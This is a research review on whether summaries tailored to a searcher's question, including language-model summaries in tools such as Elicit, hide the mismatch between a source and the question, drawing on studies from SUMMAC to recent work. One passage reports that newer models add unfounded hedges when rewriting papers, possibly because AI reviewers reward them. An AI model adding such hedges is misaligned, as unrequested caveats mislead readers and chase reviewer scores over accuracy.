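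Several of Elicit's other features should make a poor fit easier to notice. Another Elicit newsletter says the tool now tries to explain why when it cannot fill in a column. Ahmad, who works on growth at Elicit, told users that its systematic reviews and reports cover up to 500 search results and state whether each one is relevant. The faster "Find Papers" search returns up to eight papers with a summary. Elicit says the search leaves out papers it judges irrelevant, so a question nobody has studied may no longer bring up a full list.

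Elicit says its tool is meant to give no answer rather than a wrong one, but that it can still miss a paper's nuance and summarises the findings of a bad study just as it does those of a good one. Neither these statements nor the company's published error figures show how often its summaries hide a mismatch between a paper and the question.

### Guessed links in an academic search engine

The study by Schott and colleagues comes closest to showing a model inventing a link to the query. Each overview covered five results at once, whereas Elicit summarizes each source separately, but the instructions were broadly similar. The model had to write at most five simple sentences, mention every result, highlight the query's terms and bring out what each result contributed. It therefore had to find something to write even about a result that did not fit.

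The ten queries came from social scientists and included "psychosocial stress" and "sampling mobile phone survey". Three of the paper's authors compared each overview with the titles, abstracts and keywords the model had received. They discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict on the ten overviews** | | |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |
| Partially correct | 4 | 8 |
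| Incorrect | 1 | 0 |
| **Errors found** | | |
| Inaccurate or unsupported description of a result | 3 | 3 |
| Guessed link to the query | 3 | 0 |
| Result left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Formatting or language fault | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |

In one of the guesses, GPT-4o mini wrote that a result "may provide contextual insights". This is so vague that it would be difficult to prove false, but it still implies that the result has some bearing on the query, and the raters could find no evidence of that.

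Llama 4 Scout made no guesses by this count, so the instruction to relate the results to the query, which the raters blamed, can't be the whole explanation. But the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks. One of Llama's unsupported descriptions was that something "highlights the significance of social origin", and one of the ten queries was "social background". If the remark came from the overview for that query, it looks much like a guessed link that was classified as a different error. There were only three guesses in total, so reclassifying one or two errors would change the comparison.

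Schott and colleagues then tested the GPT-4o mini overviews on 30 social scientists and social science students. Each person did two ten-minute searches, one with overviews and one without, and bookmarked useful results. One search was on a topic the person knew and the other was on a topic the researchers set.

With overviews, the average workload rating fell from 28.9 to 23.7 on a 100-point scale. Participants' confidence in choosing which results to explore rose from 5.13 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of usefulness and satisfaction also rose slightly. None of these four differences was statistically significant. An exploratory analysis found lower mental demand with overviews, but this was one of six comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for making several. Half the participants preferred the version with overviews, eight preferred the version without, and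 seven had no preference.

Participants tended to agree, with an average of 5.17 out of 7, that the overviews let them tell whether results were relevant without opening them. The study had no expert judgements of relevance to compare with their choices, so we don't know if they were right. Participants could have given this rating whether the overviews helped them reject weak results or made weak results look good. The search engine also showed a preview of each result's abstract in both versions, so participants always had some neutral text to consult.

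The participants' suggestions are perhaps more useful than their ratings. Six wanted the overviews to include more facts about the studies, such as the population, design, date and place, which are much the same facts a reader needs to spot a mismatch.

### Whether better models or prompts would solve the problem

A sceptic could blame all this on old models and careless prompts. GPT-3, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 are far behind the current models, and tailoring did not prevent them from writing something like summary C, which states that the study did not include older adults.

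In late 2025, Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model answered questions about papers with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. But only 76% of its answers were accurate, supported and direct at once, and only 62% of the claims in its longer reports were well supported. Newer models have since outperformed it.

But higher accuracy would not necessarily help with a summary like A, which is arguably accurate already. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) examines the view that language models have largely solved summarisation, which it says rests on three findings: people often prefer the models' summaries to human ones, models acting as judges do too, and the models' summaries contain fewer hallucinations. A summary that concealed a mismatch could do well on all three counts.

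The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions. The models rated the conclusions, including sweeping ones, more highly than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked them. This suggests that newer models still have the habit Peters and Chin-Yee measured, though a model that prefers sweeping statements may not write them in its summaries.

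Later models also seem to have the opposite fault. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote text from research papers and added qualifications that had no basis in the original. Removing only those qualifications from 144 rewrites lowered AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. If developers use similar reviewers to train models, that might be one reason for the habit. In *CalBrief* (2026), a system designed to match the strength of its claims to the evidence was consistently too cautious, and the same models did better when simply prompted.

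However, extra caution does not solve the problem, because most of it is too general. Summary B already contains the hedge "may". A remark that more research is needed fits almost any paper, so it does not help the reader tell a good match from a bad one. The reader needs to know that the men were young and short of sleep, and a model can leave that out however cautious its wording is.

Better prompts look more promising, but they have to be specific, since a general request for accuracy backfired in most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. An instruction to explain how a paper answers the question presupposes that it does, so a capable model may produce such an explanation even when the paper doesn't answer the question. An instruction to state whether the paper answers the question, and how its participants and outcomes differ from those in the question, allows for summary C.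 Both instructions produce tailored summaries, so the sceptic is right that tailoring is not itself the problem. But developers who promise that their product will show how each paper helps have in effect chosen the first, riskier instruction.

Two other problems would remain. Search engines that extract sentences by matching words can pick the creatine paper's background sentence without a language model or prompt. A summary written from an abstract also has the abstract's faults. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear.

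A direct test of the sceptic's view would have one current model summarise the same badly matched papers at the same length under three conditions: without the question, with an instruction to explain how the paper answers it, and with an instruction to state whether it does. Counting the mismatches still visible in each set of summaries would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the instruction. Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Schott and colleagues could make this comparison, because the first study had only summaries written without a question and the second had only summaries written with one.

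## Measuring whether a summary informs readers or only makes sources look relevant

Counting the mismatches still visible in a summary doesn't measure how readers interpret it. A reader may overlook a detail that is there, or guess a missing one from the paper's title. To find out whether summaries mislead people, researchers have to ask readers to judge sources from the summaries alone, then compare those judgements with the full sources.

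The number of sources that readers accept is a poor measure by itself. If they accept more when summaries are tailored to their question, the summaries may have helped them recognise good sources, or may have made every source look better.

### Hits and false acceptances

Suppose readers accept or reject each source after reading its summary, and other judges have already decided from the full text which sources are relevant. The hit rate, H, is the share of relevant sources that readers accept. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of irrelevant sources that they accept.

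Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two rates, which *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains with a memory test. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces they saw earlier may have an excellent memory, or may say "yes" to every face. Researchers can distinguish the two only if the test also includes new faces. An experiment on summaries likewise needs irrelevant sources as well as relevant ones.

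The theory assumes that each summary leaves the reader with an impression of relevance that can be weak or strong. Relevant sources leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a bar and accepts whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar:

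d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is zero, readers accept irrelevant sources as often as relevant ones. If c is zero, readers' threshold for accepting a source is midway between the relevant and irrelevant groups. Readers are stricter when c is positive and more lenient when it is negative.

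### An invented case with 100 sources

The table compares a neutral summary with three tailored ones for a hypothetical search that returns 40 relevant and 60 irrelevant sources. Precision is the share of accepted sources that are relevant.

| Summary | H | F | Relevant sources accepted | Irrelevant sources accepted | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 20% | 24 | 12 | 67% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
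| Merely persuasive | 80% | 40% | 32 | 24 | 57% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Concealing | 80% | 60% | 32 | 36 | 47% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 32 | 12 | 73% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

All three tailored summaries raise the number of relevant sources accepted from 24 to 32. A developer who tracked only this number would think the summaries equally good.

With the persuasive summary, readers gain 8 relevant sources and 12 irrelevant ones, but they are no better or worse at telling the two apart. Someone writing a systematic review, who must not miss a study, might accept the extra irrelevant sources to get the relevant ones, but someone with time to read only three papers would not.

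Readers who realise that the persuasive summaries make every source look more relevant than it is can be stricter, and return to accepting 60% of the relevant sources and 20% of the irrelevant ones. Readers of the concealing summaries can't do this, because the details they need are missing. If they became strict enough to accept only 20% of the irrelevant sources, they would accept only 40% of the relevant ones.

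A summary that makes every source look slightly better produces exactly the same figures as a reader who has become less strict. A lower criterion, c, therefore doesn't show that the reader has changed, even though Wixted calls a change in c response bias. In an experiment that assigns readers to summaries at random, a lower c with tailored summaries would probably be an effect of the text.

Simpler scores such as accuracy and precision can also mislead, because they depend on how many of the sources are relevant. Readers judge 72 of the 100 sources correctly with the neutral summary and 68 with the persuasive one. If 60 sources had been relevant and 40 irrelevant, the persuasive summary would have scored higher, 72 to 68, with the same hit and false acceptance rates. With only 10 relevant sources in 100, precision would be 25% for the neutral summary and 18% for the persuasive one.

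If nobody has studied a question, there are no relevant sources, so H and d′ are undefined and only F matters. On a list of eight papers, readers would falsely accept an average of 1.6 with the neutral summary, 3.2 with the persuasive one and 4.8 with the concealing one. The claim about tailored summaries is most worrying in this situation, so experimenters should report F as well as d′. The claim's fourth premise also predicts a rise in F, whether from persuasion or concealment.

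The formula for d′ assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. This may well be wrong for search results, where some irrelevant sources are obviously off topic and others are near misses like the creatine paper. Concealment would mostly affect the near misses. Wixted describes a test that avoids setting a bar by showing people one item of each kind and asking them to choose. If the assumptions held, readers in the invented case would pick the relevant source 78% of the time with either the neutral or the persuasive summary, 66% with the concealing one and 88% with the informative one. This test can't detect a summary that only persuades, because making both sources look more relevant by the same amount doesn't change which looks better.

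### Satisfaction and promotion in recommender systems

People who build recommender systems face a similar problem, because explaining a recommendation can mean justifying it or making it clear. *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) distinguishes explanations that promote a book by making people want it from those that serve readers' satisfaction by helping them predict how much they will like it.

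The test compares the rating people give after seeing only the explanation with the rating they give after using the item. If the first rating is usually higher, the explanation oversells the item.

The average gap is not enough, for much the same reason that c is not enough. Researchers also need to check whether the first and later ratings rise and fall together. Suppose a reader rates two books 4 out of 5 each from their explanations, and later rates one 5 and the other 3. The average gap is zero, but the explanations did not help the reader choose between the books. If the first ratings had been 5 and 4 and the later ones 4 and 3, the explanations would have led the reader to overrate both books but rank them correctly.

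Liang, Devlin and Tait (2006) proposed scoring search summaries on "representativeness and judgeability" in *Evaluating Web Search Result Summaries*, and used the scores to compare their own system with Google. The names of the two measures suggest a similar distinction. A reader could find summary B, "Creatine may support memory in older adults", very easy to judge from, even though it represents the paper badly.

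A reader's later rating is enough to establish whether they liked a book, but a reader can misjudge a scientific paper even after reading all of it. Experiments on search therefore need either independent judges or some way to account for readers' mistakes.

### Excerpts and full newspaper articles

In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) measured d′ and c for real readers. Each of 48 participants, nearly all of them students, judged 120 New York Times articles on six topics. NIST's assessors had judged half of the articles on each topic relevant. For three topics the participants saw full articles, and for the other three they saw only one paragraph from each article, with time limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

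A program trained on NIST's judgements chose the paragraph that looked most relevant to the topic. One might expect this to cause many false acceptances, since the program showed even an irrelevant article at its most promising. The averages were:

| Measure | Full article | Excerpt | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| False acceptance rate | 26% | 27% | No |
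| d′ | 1.15 | 1.25 | No |
| c | 0.18 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Time per article | 14.9 seconds | 10.6 seconds | Yes |

The thesis gives c, the measure of response bias, with the opposite sign and so describes the readers as liberal. They were slightly strict, since they missed about 35% of the relevant articles and accepted about 26% of the irrelevant ones. Excerpts made them less strict but added few false acceptances.

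This counts against the claim, at least for extracts from news. But a paragraph has much more room for detail than a one-line summary, and the results varied by topic. The topic on human smuggling covered only incidents involving ten or more people. Accuracy on that topic was 73% with full articles and 66% with excerpts, perhaps because some excerpts omitted the number of people. On the use of dogs in law enforcement, where almost any mention counted, accuracy was 63% with full articles and 80% with excerpts. Accuracy was higher with excerpts on three topics and lower on three. Rahbariasl did not test these differences, and different people read the two versions of each topic, so the explanation is only a guess.

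Participants wrongly accepted about 34% of the irrelevant articles that search systems tended to rank highly, compared with 14% of those ranked lower. An experiment that uses only obviously irrelevant sources would therefore provide little evidence about how readers judge less obvious ones.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports a study with 60 participants and the same three time limits. Again, summaries made judging faster without significantly affecting its quality. Participants found the task easiest, and the experience best, when they had summaries and a 60-second limit. But there may still be a difference in quality that did not reach significance, and overall quality can stay the same while false acceptances and hits both rise.

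### Bing's snippets before and after opening the page

Kazai and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary web search, in which judges rated Bing results first from the snippet and then from the page. The researchers sampled 1,000 queries at random from Bing's logs and collected about 12,000 query-page pairs. The same experienced judge gave both ratings for each pair, on a five-point scale.

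The page was useful in 48% of cases, because it led the judge either to revise the first rating or to confirm it. Judges revised the rating in 59% of those cases, which is about 28% of all pairs. Of the revisions, 54% corrected an overestimate and 46% corrected an underestimate. As shares of all pairs, the results come to roughly this:

| Effect of seeing the page | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
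| None; the judge did not need it | 52% |
| Confirmed the first rating | 20% |
| Lowered the rating | 15% |
| Raised the rating | 13% |

Snippets made pages look too relevant slightly more often than they made them look not relevant enough. With about 3,400 revisions, a split of 54 to 46 is unlikely to be chance if the revisions were independent. Kazai and colleagues suggest that website owners may have manipulated how their pages appear in search results, or that judges may have looked for confirmation of what the snippet led them to expect.

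Part of the revision could be noise. Agreement between judges was 0.44 from the snippets and 0.53 with the pages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges who agree this little would probably revise some ratings in both directions even if every snippet were fair. But judges may also have been reluctant to change a rating they had just given, which would make the true error larger than it appears.

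An overestimate also isn't necessarily a false acceptance. A judge who lowered a page from the top grade to the next one down had overestimated it, but the page may still have been relevant. Calculating F and d′ requires the number of ratings that crossed the line between irrelevant and relevant, which the published figures don't show.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. Judges tended to overestimate the relevance of pages when the query was long and underestimate it when the query was short. A long query probably sets more conditions, so a page can fall short in more ways that a snippet might not show. The overestimates therefore fit the claim that summaries can hide weakly relevant sources.

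They also overestimated more when the snippet was long, which suggests that more text may not help expose a mismatch. The association doesn't prove that length was the cause, because Bing's longer snippets may have differed from its shorter ones in other ways.

When queries were phrased as questions, judges tended to underestimate the page's relevance. Kazai and colleagues concluded that the snippets failed to convince people that the page answered their question. This goes against the claim that summaries written to answer a question can hide weakly relevant sources. But Bing's snippets in this study were short extracts, and an extract often stops before the answer or leaves out the context needed to recognise it. A model that writes a sentence on how a page answers the question could remove that problem and might make pages look more relevant than they are, but results from 2022 can't show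 whether it does.

Missing query words, the problem described earlier, were the stated reason for about 55% of overestimates. Underestimates had more varied causes. In 22% of them, judges could not point to any text on the page that explained the error, and in 40% of those cases the reason was a video or other content that a text snippet would not have captured.

### Health snippets and the page's conclusion

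A reader can correctly judge that a page is on topic and still get its conclusion wrong. *The Impact of Snippet Reliability on Misinformation in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Stern and colleagues, 2024) tested this with seven questions about treatments, such as whether acupuncture helps with chronic asthma. Reviews of the research had found each treatment ineffective or the evidence inconclusive.

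For one question about the plant roselle and high blood pressure, Google showed an extract from a review of the research. The extract described a single study in which blood pressure fell from 146/98 to 130/86. The full review found the evidence too uncertain to support any conclusion. Every word of the extract came from the page, but someone who read only the extract would probably think roselle lowers blood pressure.

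For the experiment, two annotators read each page and recorded whether it presented the treatment as effective, ineffective or inconclusive. The researchers kept 42 pages on which the annotators agreed. Online participants then saw only titles and snippets of up to 160 characters, and said what each page concluded. Ten people judged each snippet, which gave 420 answers for each of three kinds of snippet:

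| Snippet | Participant saw no conclusion | Participant's reading differed from the page | Participant's reading matched the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Built around the information need | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chosen by a trained person | 9% | 12% | 79% |

With Google's snippets, participants' mistakes tended to be optimistic. Among participants who thought an inconclusive page reached a conclusion, 59% took it to say that the treatment worked. With the snippets built around the information need, the figure was 21%.

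One can also calculate d′ from the published counts by treating "the page says it works" as an acceptance. With Google's snippets, participants gave this answer for 43% of the pages that said so and 36% of the pages that did not, so d′ is only about 0.2. With the need-focused snippets, the rates were 73% and 10%, for a d′ of about 1.9. With the snippets chosen by a person, they were 81% and 2%, for a d′ of about 2.9. These figures pool all the pages and participants, and they measure how well readers recognised a positive conclusion rather than how well they judged relevance.

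Participants did not seem to notice how poorly Google's snippets informed them. After reading a page of results, they rated their confidence in their view of the treatment at 7.0 out of 10 with Google's snippets, 6.9 with the need-focused ones and 6.8 with those chosen by a person. Confidence ratings are therefore a poor substitute for checking readers' answers.

The problem is probably smaller in everyday searching than these numbers suggest. Hashavit and colleagues chose treatments that produced a range of conclusions, and they excluded pages whose titles gave the answer away. They also excluded pages with no conclusion about the treatment, so the experiment did not include sources that are on topic but don't answer the question. In one respect, the test may have understated the problem, because the researchers gave Google neutral queries such as "roselle for hypertension". They expected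 a query such as "Is roselle effective?" to produce more optimistic snippets, but left this for later work.

The results seem to suggest that a search engine should tailor its snippets more closely. Snippets aimed at what the user wanted to know did much better than Google's, which matched the words of the query and did badly. This supports the view that a tailored summary can be informative.

However, the need-focused method may owe its success to something other than tailoring. Its main component was a model trained on 2,837 medical abstracts to predict whether a text presents a treatment as effective, ineffective or inconclusive. To choose a snippet, the program removed one sentence at a time and measured how far the model's score for its prediction fell:

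Contribution of a sentence = score for the whole text − score without that sentence

It then showed the sentence with the largest contribution. The names of the treatment and condition helped select which parts of the page the model read, but the model did not receive them as input. In effect, the program looked for the sentence that best expressed the page's overall conclusion, which a good neutral abstract would usually contain too. For the asthma page, the program chose a statement that there was insufficient evidence to recommend acupuncture, while Google showed a definition of acupuncture.

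### Why a comparison with the full source is not enough

These experiments measure what readers lose, or occasionally gain, by judging from a tailored summary instead of the full source. The loss has at least two possible causes, the tailoring and the summary's much shorter length.

Suppose readers falsely accept 10% of irrelevant sources when they read them in full and 30% when they read tailored summaries. If they would also accept 30% with neutral summaries of the same length, the whole increase comes from brevity. If they would accept 15%, most of the increase comes from tailoring. If they would accept 40%, tailoring has reduced false acceptances. Comparing tailored summaries only with full sources would give the same result in all three cases.

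Tombros and Sanderson's experiment included both neutral summaries and summaries tailored to the question, which is one reason it still matters. None of the other experiments described here showed any group of readers neutral summaries. Hashavit and colleagues compared three kinds of snippet, but all were meant to serve the question. Without a neutral comparison, these other experiments can't establish how often tailoring conceals a mismatch.

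A fair test would compare neutral summaries with summaries tailored to the question, using the same sources and the same length. No reader should judge the same source twice, because remembering the first summary would affect the second judgment. Independent judges would decide from the full text which sources are relevant, and the irrelevant ones would include many that are nearly relevant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 20% to 40%, at the usual significance threshold, an experiment would need about 80 judgements of irrelevant sources for each kind of summary. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100. Both figures assume independent judgements. Several judgements by one reader or of one source are not fully independent, so more would be needed in practice. A small experiment could easily miss a rise of five percentage points, which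 would matter to a search engine with millions of users.

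## Experiments comparing tailored with neutral summaries

Most experiments that compare tailored with neutral summaries date from 1998 to 2006, when nearly all summaries were extracts. Tailored summaries were made of sentences or passages that matched the query, and neutral ones were usually the opening of the document. The best-known experiment is Tombros and Sanderson's, from 1998.

### Tombros and Sanderson's experiment

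Tombros and Sanderson randomly assigned 20 people, mainly postgraduate students, to two groups of ten. Each person worked on five queries from TREC, so each group completed 50 searches.

For each query, a search program ranked Wall Street Journal articles by how well they matched the title of a TREC topic. Participants saw the top 50 and had five minutes to mark as many relevant articles as they could, working down the list. They could open any article in full and had the whole topic description, which explained what counted as relevant. For example, for a topic on how foreign textile imports affected the US textile industry, both positive and negative effects counted, and the industry included dyeing, weaving and research.

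Tombros and Sanderson showed one group a tailored extract of up to five sentences from each article, chosen partly by the query score described earlier. They showed the other group each article's title and first three sentences. They then compared both groups' choices with the judgements of TREC assessors.

This design had a reasonable chance of showing whether summaries hid an article's irrelevance. The search program had picked the articles because they shared words with the query, so many of the irrelevant ones were probably close to its topic.

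| Measure | Tailored extract | Title and first three sentences | Opening, matched in length to the extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Precision | 55.3% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| Articles examined per query | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Share of articles opened in full | 1.3% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Helpfulness (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Recall here is the hit rate among the articles a participant examined, so not reaching the end of the list did not lower a participant's recall. Recall and precision both differed statistically significantly between the first two columns.

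The last column comes from a second run. At a symposium, someone suggested that the tailored group might have done better because it saw more text, so Tombros and Sanderson repeated the neutral condition with openings as long as the extracts. Recall and precision hardly changed, so length does not explain the advantage in accuracy. But the advantage in speed disappeared, since people with the longer openings examined slightly more articles than the tailored group. Only the neutral condition was rerun, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups in this comparison, but the two neutral groups performed so similarly that this is probably a minor problem.

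Readers of the tailored extracts opened almost none of the articles, yet they judged more accurately than people who opened between a sixth and a quarter of them. If the extracts had often hidden mismatches, we would expect their readers to have judged less accurately.

The result closest to the claim comes from searches in which none of the articles a participant examined was relevant, so accepting any of them was a mistake. Participants accepted at least one article in four of eight such searches in the tailored group, and in eight of nine in the first neutral group. This points against concealment, because readers of tailored extracts seem to have been better at noticing that none of the articles they had seen was relevant.

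But 17 cases are very few. If the cases were independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13, so a gap at least this unusual would occur about one time in eight even if the type of summary made no difference. Tombros and Sanderson did not report the equivalent figure for the length-matched run.

The averages allow a rough estimate of false acceptances across all the searches:

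False acceptances per relevant article = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

This gives 0.656 × (1 ÷ 0.553 − 1), or about 0.53, for the tailored group and about 0.60 for the length-matched neutral group. For every 100 relevant articles they examined, readers wrongly accepted about 53 irrelevant ones with tailored extracts and 60 with openings. This is a rough inference because it combines recall and precision figures already averaged over queries, which is not the same as averaging the true counts. Tombros and Sanderson also did not explain how they averaged searches with no relevant articles, for which recall is undefined.

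If the estimate is about right, tailoring mainly helped people find relevant articles. They found 66 out of every 100 instead of 48, while their false acceptances fell only slightly.

TREC's low threshold for relevance also limits what the experiment can show. One or two sentences can make an article relevant, and Tombros and Sanderson pointed out that their program suited this threshold because a high density of query words can mark those sentences. If an extract displays the only two useful sentences in an article about something else and the reader accepts the article, that counts as a hit, even if a stricter judge would call the article weak evidence. The results therefore show how readers handled articles with nothing useful in them, but provide little evidence about the weakly relevant sources that the claim is about.

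### Tailored extracts in SUMMAC

In May 1998 the US government completed a much larger evaluation, known as SUMMAC. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that the evaluation tested 16 summarisation systems on 51 professional information analysts, who each worked for about 16 to 20 hours.

The "ad hoc" task used 20 topics with 50 articles each, almost all of them news stories. Between a quarter and three quarters of the articles for each topic were relevant to it. Each system knew the topic and produced two summaries of every article, one of any length and one limited to 10% of the article's length. An analyst saw one text at a time and decided whether the article was relevant, without knowing whether the text was a summary or the full article. Some of the texts were the first 10% of an article, which provides a neutral comparison for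 the shorter tailored summaries.

The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Text shown | Average time | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59 seconds | 59% | 22% |
| Tailored summary of any length | 33 seconds | 56% | 22% |
| Tailored summary, at most 10% | 20 seconds | 44% | 18% |
| First 10% of the article | 23 seconds | 31% | 13% |

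The longer tailored summaries were almost as good as the full articles and took little more than half the time. The shorter ones made analysts miss more of the relevant articles but did not make them accept more of the irrelevant ones. Mani and colleagues concluded that the summaries' main fault was leaving out relevant information. The comparison with full articles therefore shows no sign that tailored summaries hide weak relevance.

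Analysts who saw short tailored summaries accepted more of the relevant articles than those who saw openings, but also more of the irrelevant ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 with openings and 0.7 with tailored summaries, while the criterion (c) fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. Tailoring made the analysts readier to accept an article but only slightly better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones, which resembles the effect of the "merely persuasive" summary in the invented case.

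Mani and colleagues reported a significantly higher F-score for the short tailored summaries, 0.53 against 0.42. The F-score combines precision and recall but leaves out correct rejections, so readers can raise their score by accepting more articles without judging relevance much more accurately.

The openings are too unreliable a baseline to settle the question. Each analyst judged only 20 of them, or about 420 in all, compared with about 10,000 short tailored summaries. Sanderson, who took part in SUMMAC, wrote in *Accurate user directed summarization from existing tools* that, for unknown reasons, the organisers had not properly established this baseline.

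Sanderson had tried the same comparison informally before the main evaluation. Each tailored summary was a single passage, a tenth of the article's length, taken from where the topic's words were densest. He and one other person each judged half of a practice set of ten topics with 100 articles per topic, once from the tailored passages and once from the articles' openings, cut to the same length.

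Recall was 69% with the tailored passages and 32% with the openings, while precision was 68% and 71%. By the formula above, false acceptances per relevant article were about 0.32 with tailored passages and 0.13 with openings. Tailoring more than doubled both the number of relevant articles the judges found and the number of irrelevant ones they accepted. If half of the articles were relevant, d′ would be about 1.0 for the tailored passages and 0.7 for the openings, so tailoring probably helped the judges distinguish relevant articles from irrelevant ones. But there were only two judges, one of them had designed the system, and both judged the same articles twice.

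In all three comparisons, tailored extracts helped people find relevant articles. False acceptances fell slightly in Tombros and Sanderson's experiment but rose in the other two, possibly because people responded differently to openings that did not mention the topic. SUMMAC's analysts and Sanderson's two judges mostly seem to have rejected such articles, which avoids false acceptances but misses many relevant articles. Tombros and Sanderson had asked for as many relevant articles as possible, which may have encouraged their readers to guess. By the same rough arithmetic, their neutral group accepted nearly as many articles in total as the tailored group, whereas Sanderson's judges accepted fewer than half as many from openings as from tailored passages.

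In one of Sanderson's examples, the topic was the main function, funding and resources of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A newspaper article about a fire in the Oakland hills opened with a helicopter sowing seed on the burnt ground. Further down, it reported that FEMA had $47,700 in housing checks ready for victims. The tailored passage showed this and the opening did not, so only the tailored passage led to the correct answer under TREC's rule. But someone who wanted to know what FEMA does and how much money it has would learn very little from the article. In SUMMAC and Sanderson's test, as in the 1998 experiment, readers are scored as correct for accepting a source that is mostly about something else.

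Sanderson suspected that this lenient rule had made SUMMAC's tailored task too easy, and that tailored summaries might be less useful under a different definition of relevance.

### SUMMAC's neutral summaries

SUMMAC also tested neutral summaries, in its "categorization" task. This time the systems were not given the topic. The 24 analysts read a summary or a full article and placed it in one of five categories or in none. The task used ten topics with 100 articles each.

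Analysts correctly categorised 45% of the articles that belonged in a category when they read the full text, 42% when they read neutral summaries with no length limit, and 34% when they read neutral summaries limited to 10% of the article's length. Of the articles that belonged in no category, they wrongly put 28% in one after reading the full text and about a quarter after reading either kind of summary. The short summaries cut the average time from 43 to 25 seconds, but the longer ones saved no time.

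With short summaries, the rate of false acceptances was 18% in the ad hoc task, where the summaries were tailored, and about 24% in the categorization task, where they were not. This difference is weak evidence for an effect of tailoring, because analysts who read full articles instead of summaries showed a gap of the same size, 22% in the ad hoc task and 28% in categorization. Something else about the tasks must account for their gap. The ad hoc task asked for a yes or no, while categorization offered six choices, and the topics, articles, analysts' instructions and many of the systems also differed.

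A comparison within the categorization task would not show the effect of tailoring either, because neither kind of summary was tailored. A programming error also ruined the task's baseline by showing every analyst the same 20 openings.

Human disagreement adds noise to both tasks. Pairs of analysts who judged the same full articles agreed 69% of the time in the ad hoc task and 56% in categorization. Some of the apparent false acceptances are therefore differences of opinion with TREC's assessors, which could make a real effect of the summaries harder to detect.

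### Live web searches

In *A task-oriented study on the influencing effects of query-biased summarisation*, White, Jose and Ruthven (2003) tested tailored extracts in live web searches. They gave 24 people with varying search experience four tasks each, such as finding five hotels in Paris with online booking or gathering information on dust allergies at work, and allowed up to ten minutes per task.

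Each participant used four systems, one for each task. Two were Google and AltaVista, which was then a major rival to Google, with their names hidden. The other two added a window that, when the user pointed at a result, displayed up to four sentences from the page, tailored to the query.

| Search engine | Average time without the window | Average time with the window |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 min 53 s | 6 min 31 s |
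| AltaVista | 9 min 21 s | 6 min 47 s |

People also sent fewer than half as many queries with the window, and 23 of the 24 ranked a system with the window first or second. According to the paper's table, people finished 19 of 48 tasks with the window and 13 of 48 without it, though the text gives a somewhat lower figure for the plain engines.

The times and completions are hard to reconcile. White and colleagues recorded ten minutes for every unfinished task. If 29 of the 48 tasks with the window were unfinished, the other 19 would have taken only about a minute and a half on average. This seems too quick for a task like finding five hotels, so they may have used a looser definition of completion for the times than for the table.

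Even if the times are right, tailoring is probably not why the window saved time. The window saved 2 minutes 34 seconds with AltaVista and 2 minutes 22 seconds with Google, although Google's ordinary snippets were already tailored to the query in 2001, when the experiment took place, and AltaVista's were not. If tailoring were the main cause, the window should have helped AltaVista's users much more than Google's. The window's summaries were also longer and more up to date than the ordinary ones, and the interface was different. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

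White and colleagues did not count how often people wrongly accepted a page, so the study did not directly measure whether tailored summaries hide weakly relevant sources. People rated Google's snippets as more useful than AltaVista's, but the time they took and the number of tasks they completed did not differ significantly between the two unmodified engines.

### Other tasks, other results

In *Evaluation of a Query-biased Document Summarisation Approach*, Wu, Wilkinson and Paris measured whether searchers could answer questions within five minutes, such as whether the Qing or the Ming was China's last dynasty. One system showed each document's title and first 20 words, and the other showed its title and the three sentences that best matched the query. The matching sentences raised the success rate by 38% in an experiment with news and by 34% in one with web pages.

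This result clearly favors tailoring, and the searchers had to cite documents that supported their answers. But the tailored descriptions contained much more text. The questions also suited tailored descriptions, because even an article on another topic could answer them. An article about a record price for a Ming vase, for example, can supply the dynasty's dates. The context of a sentence matters far more when the question is about the effects of a treatment.

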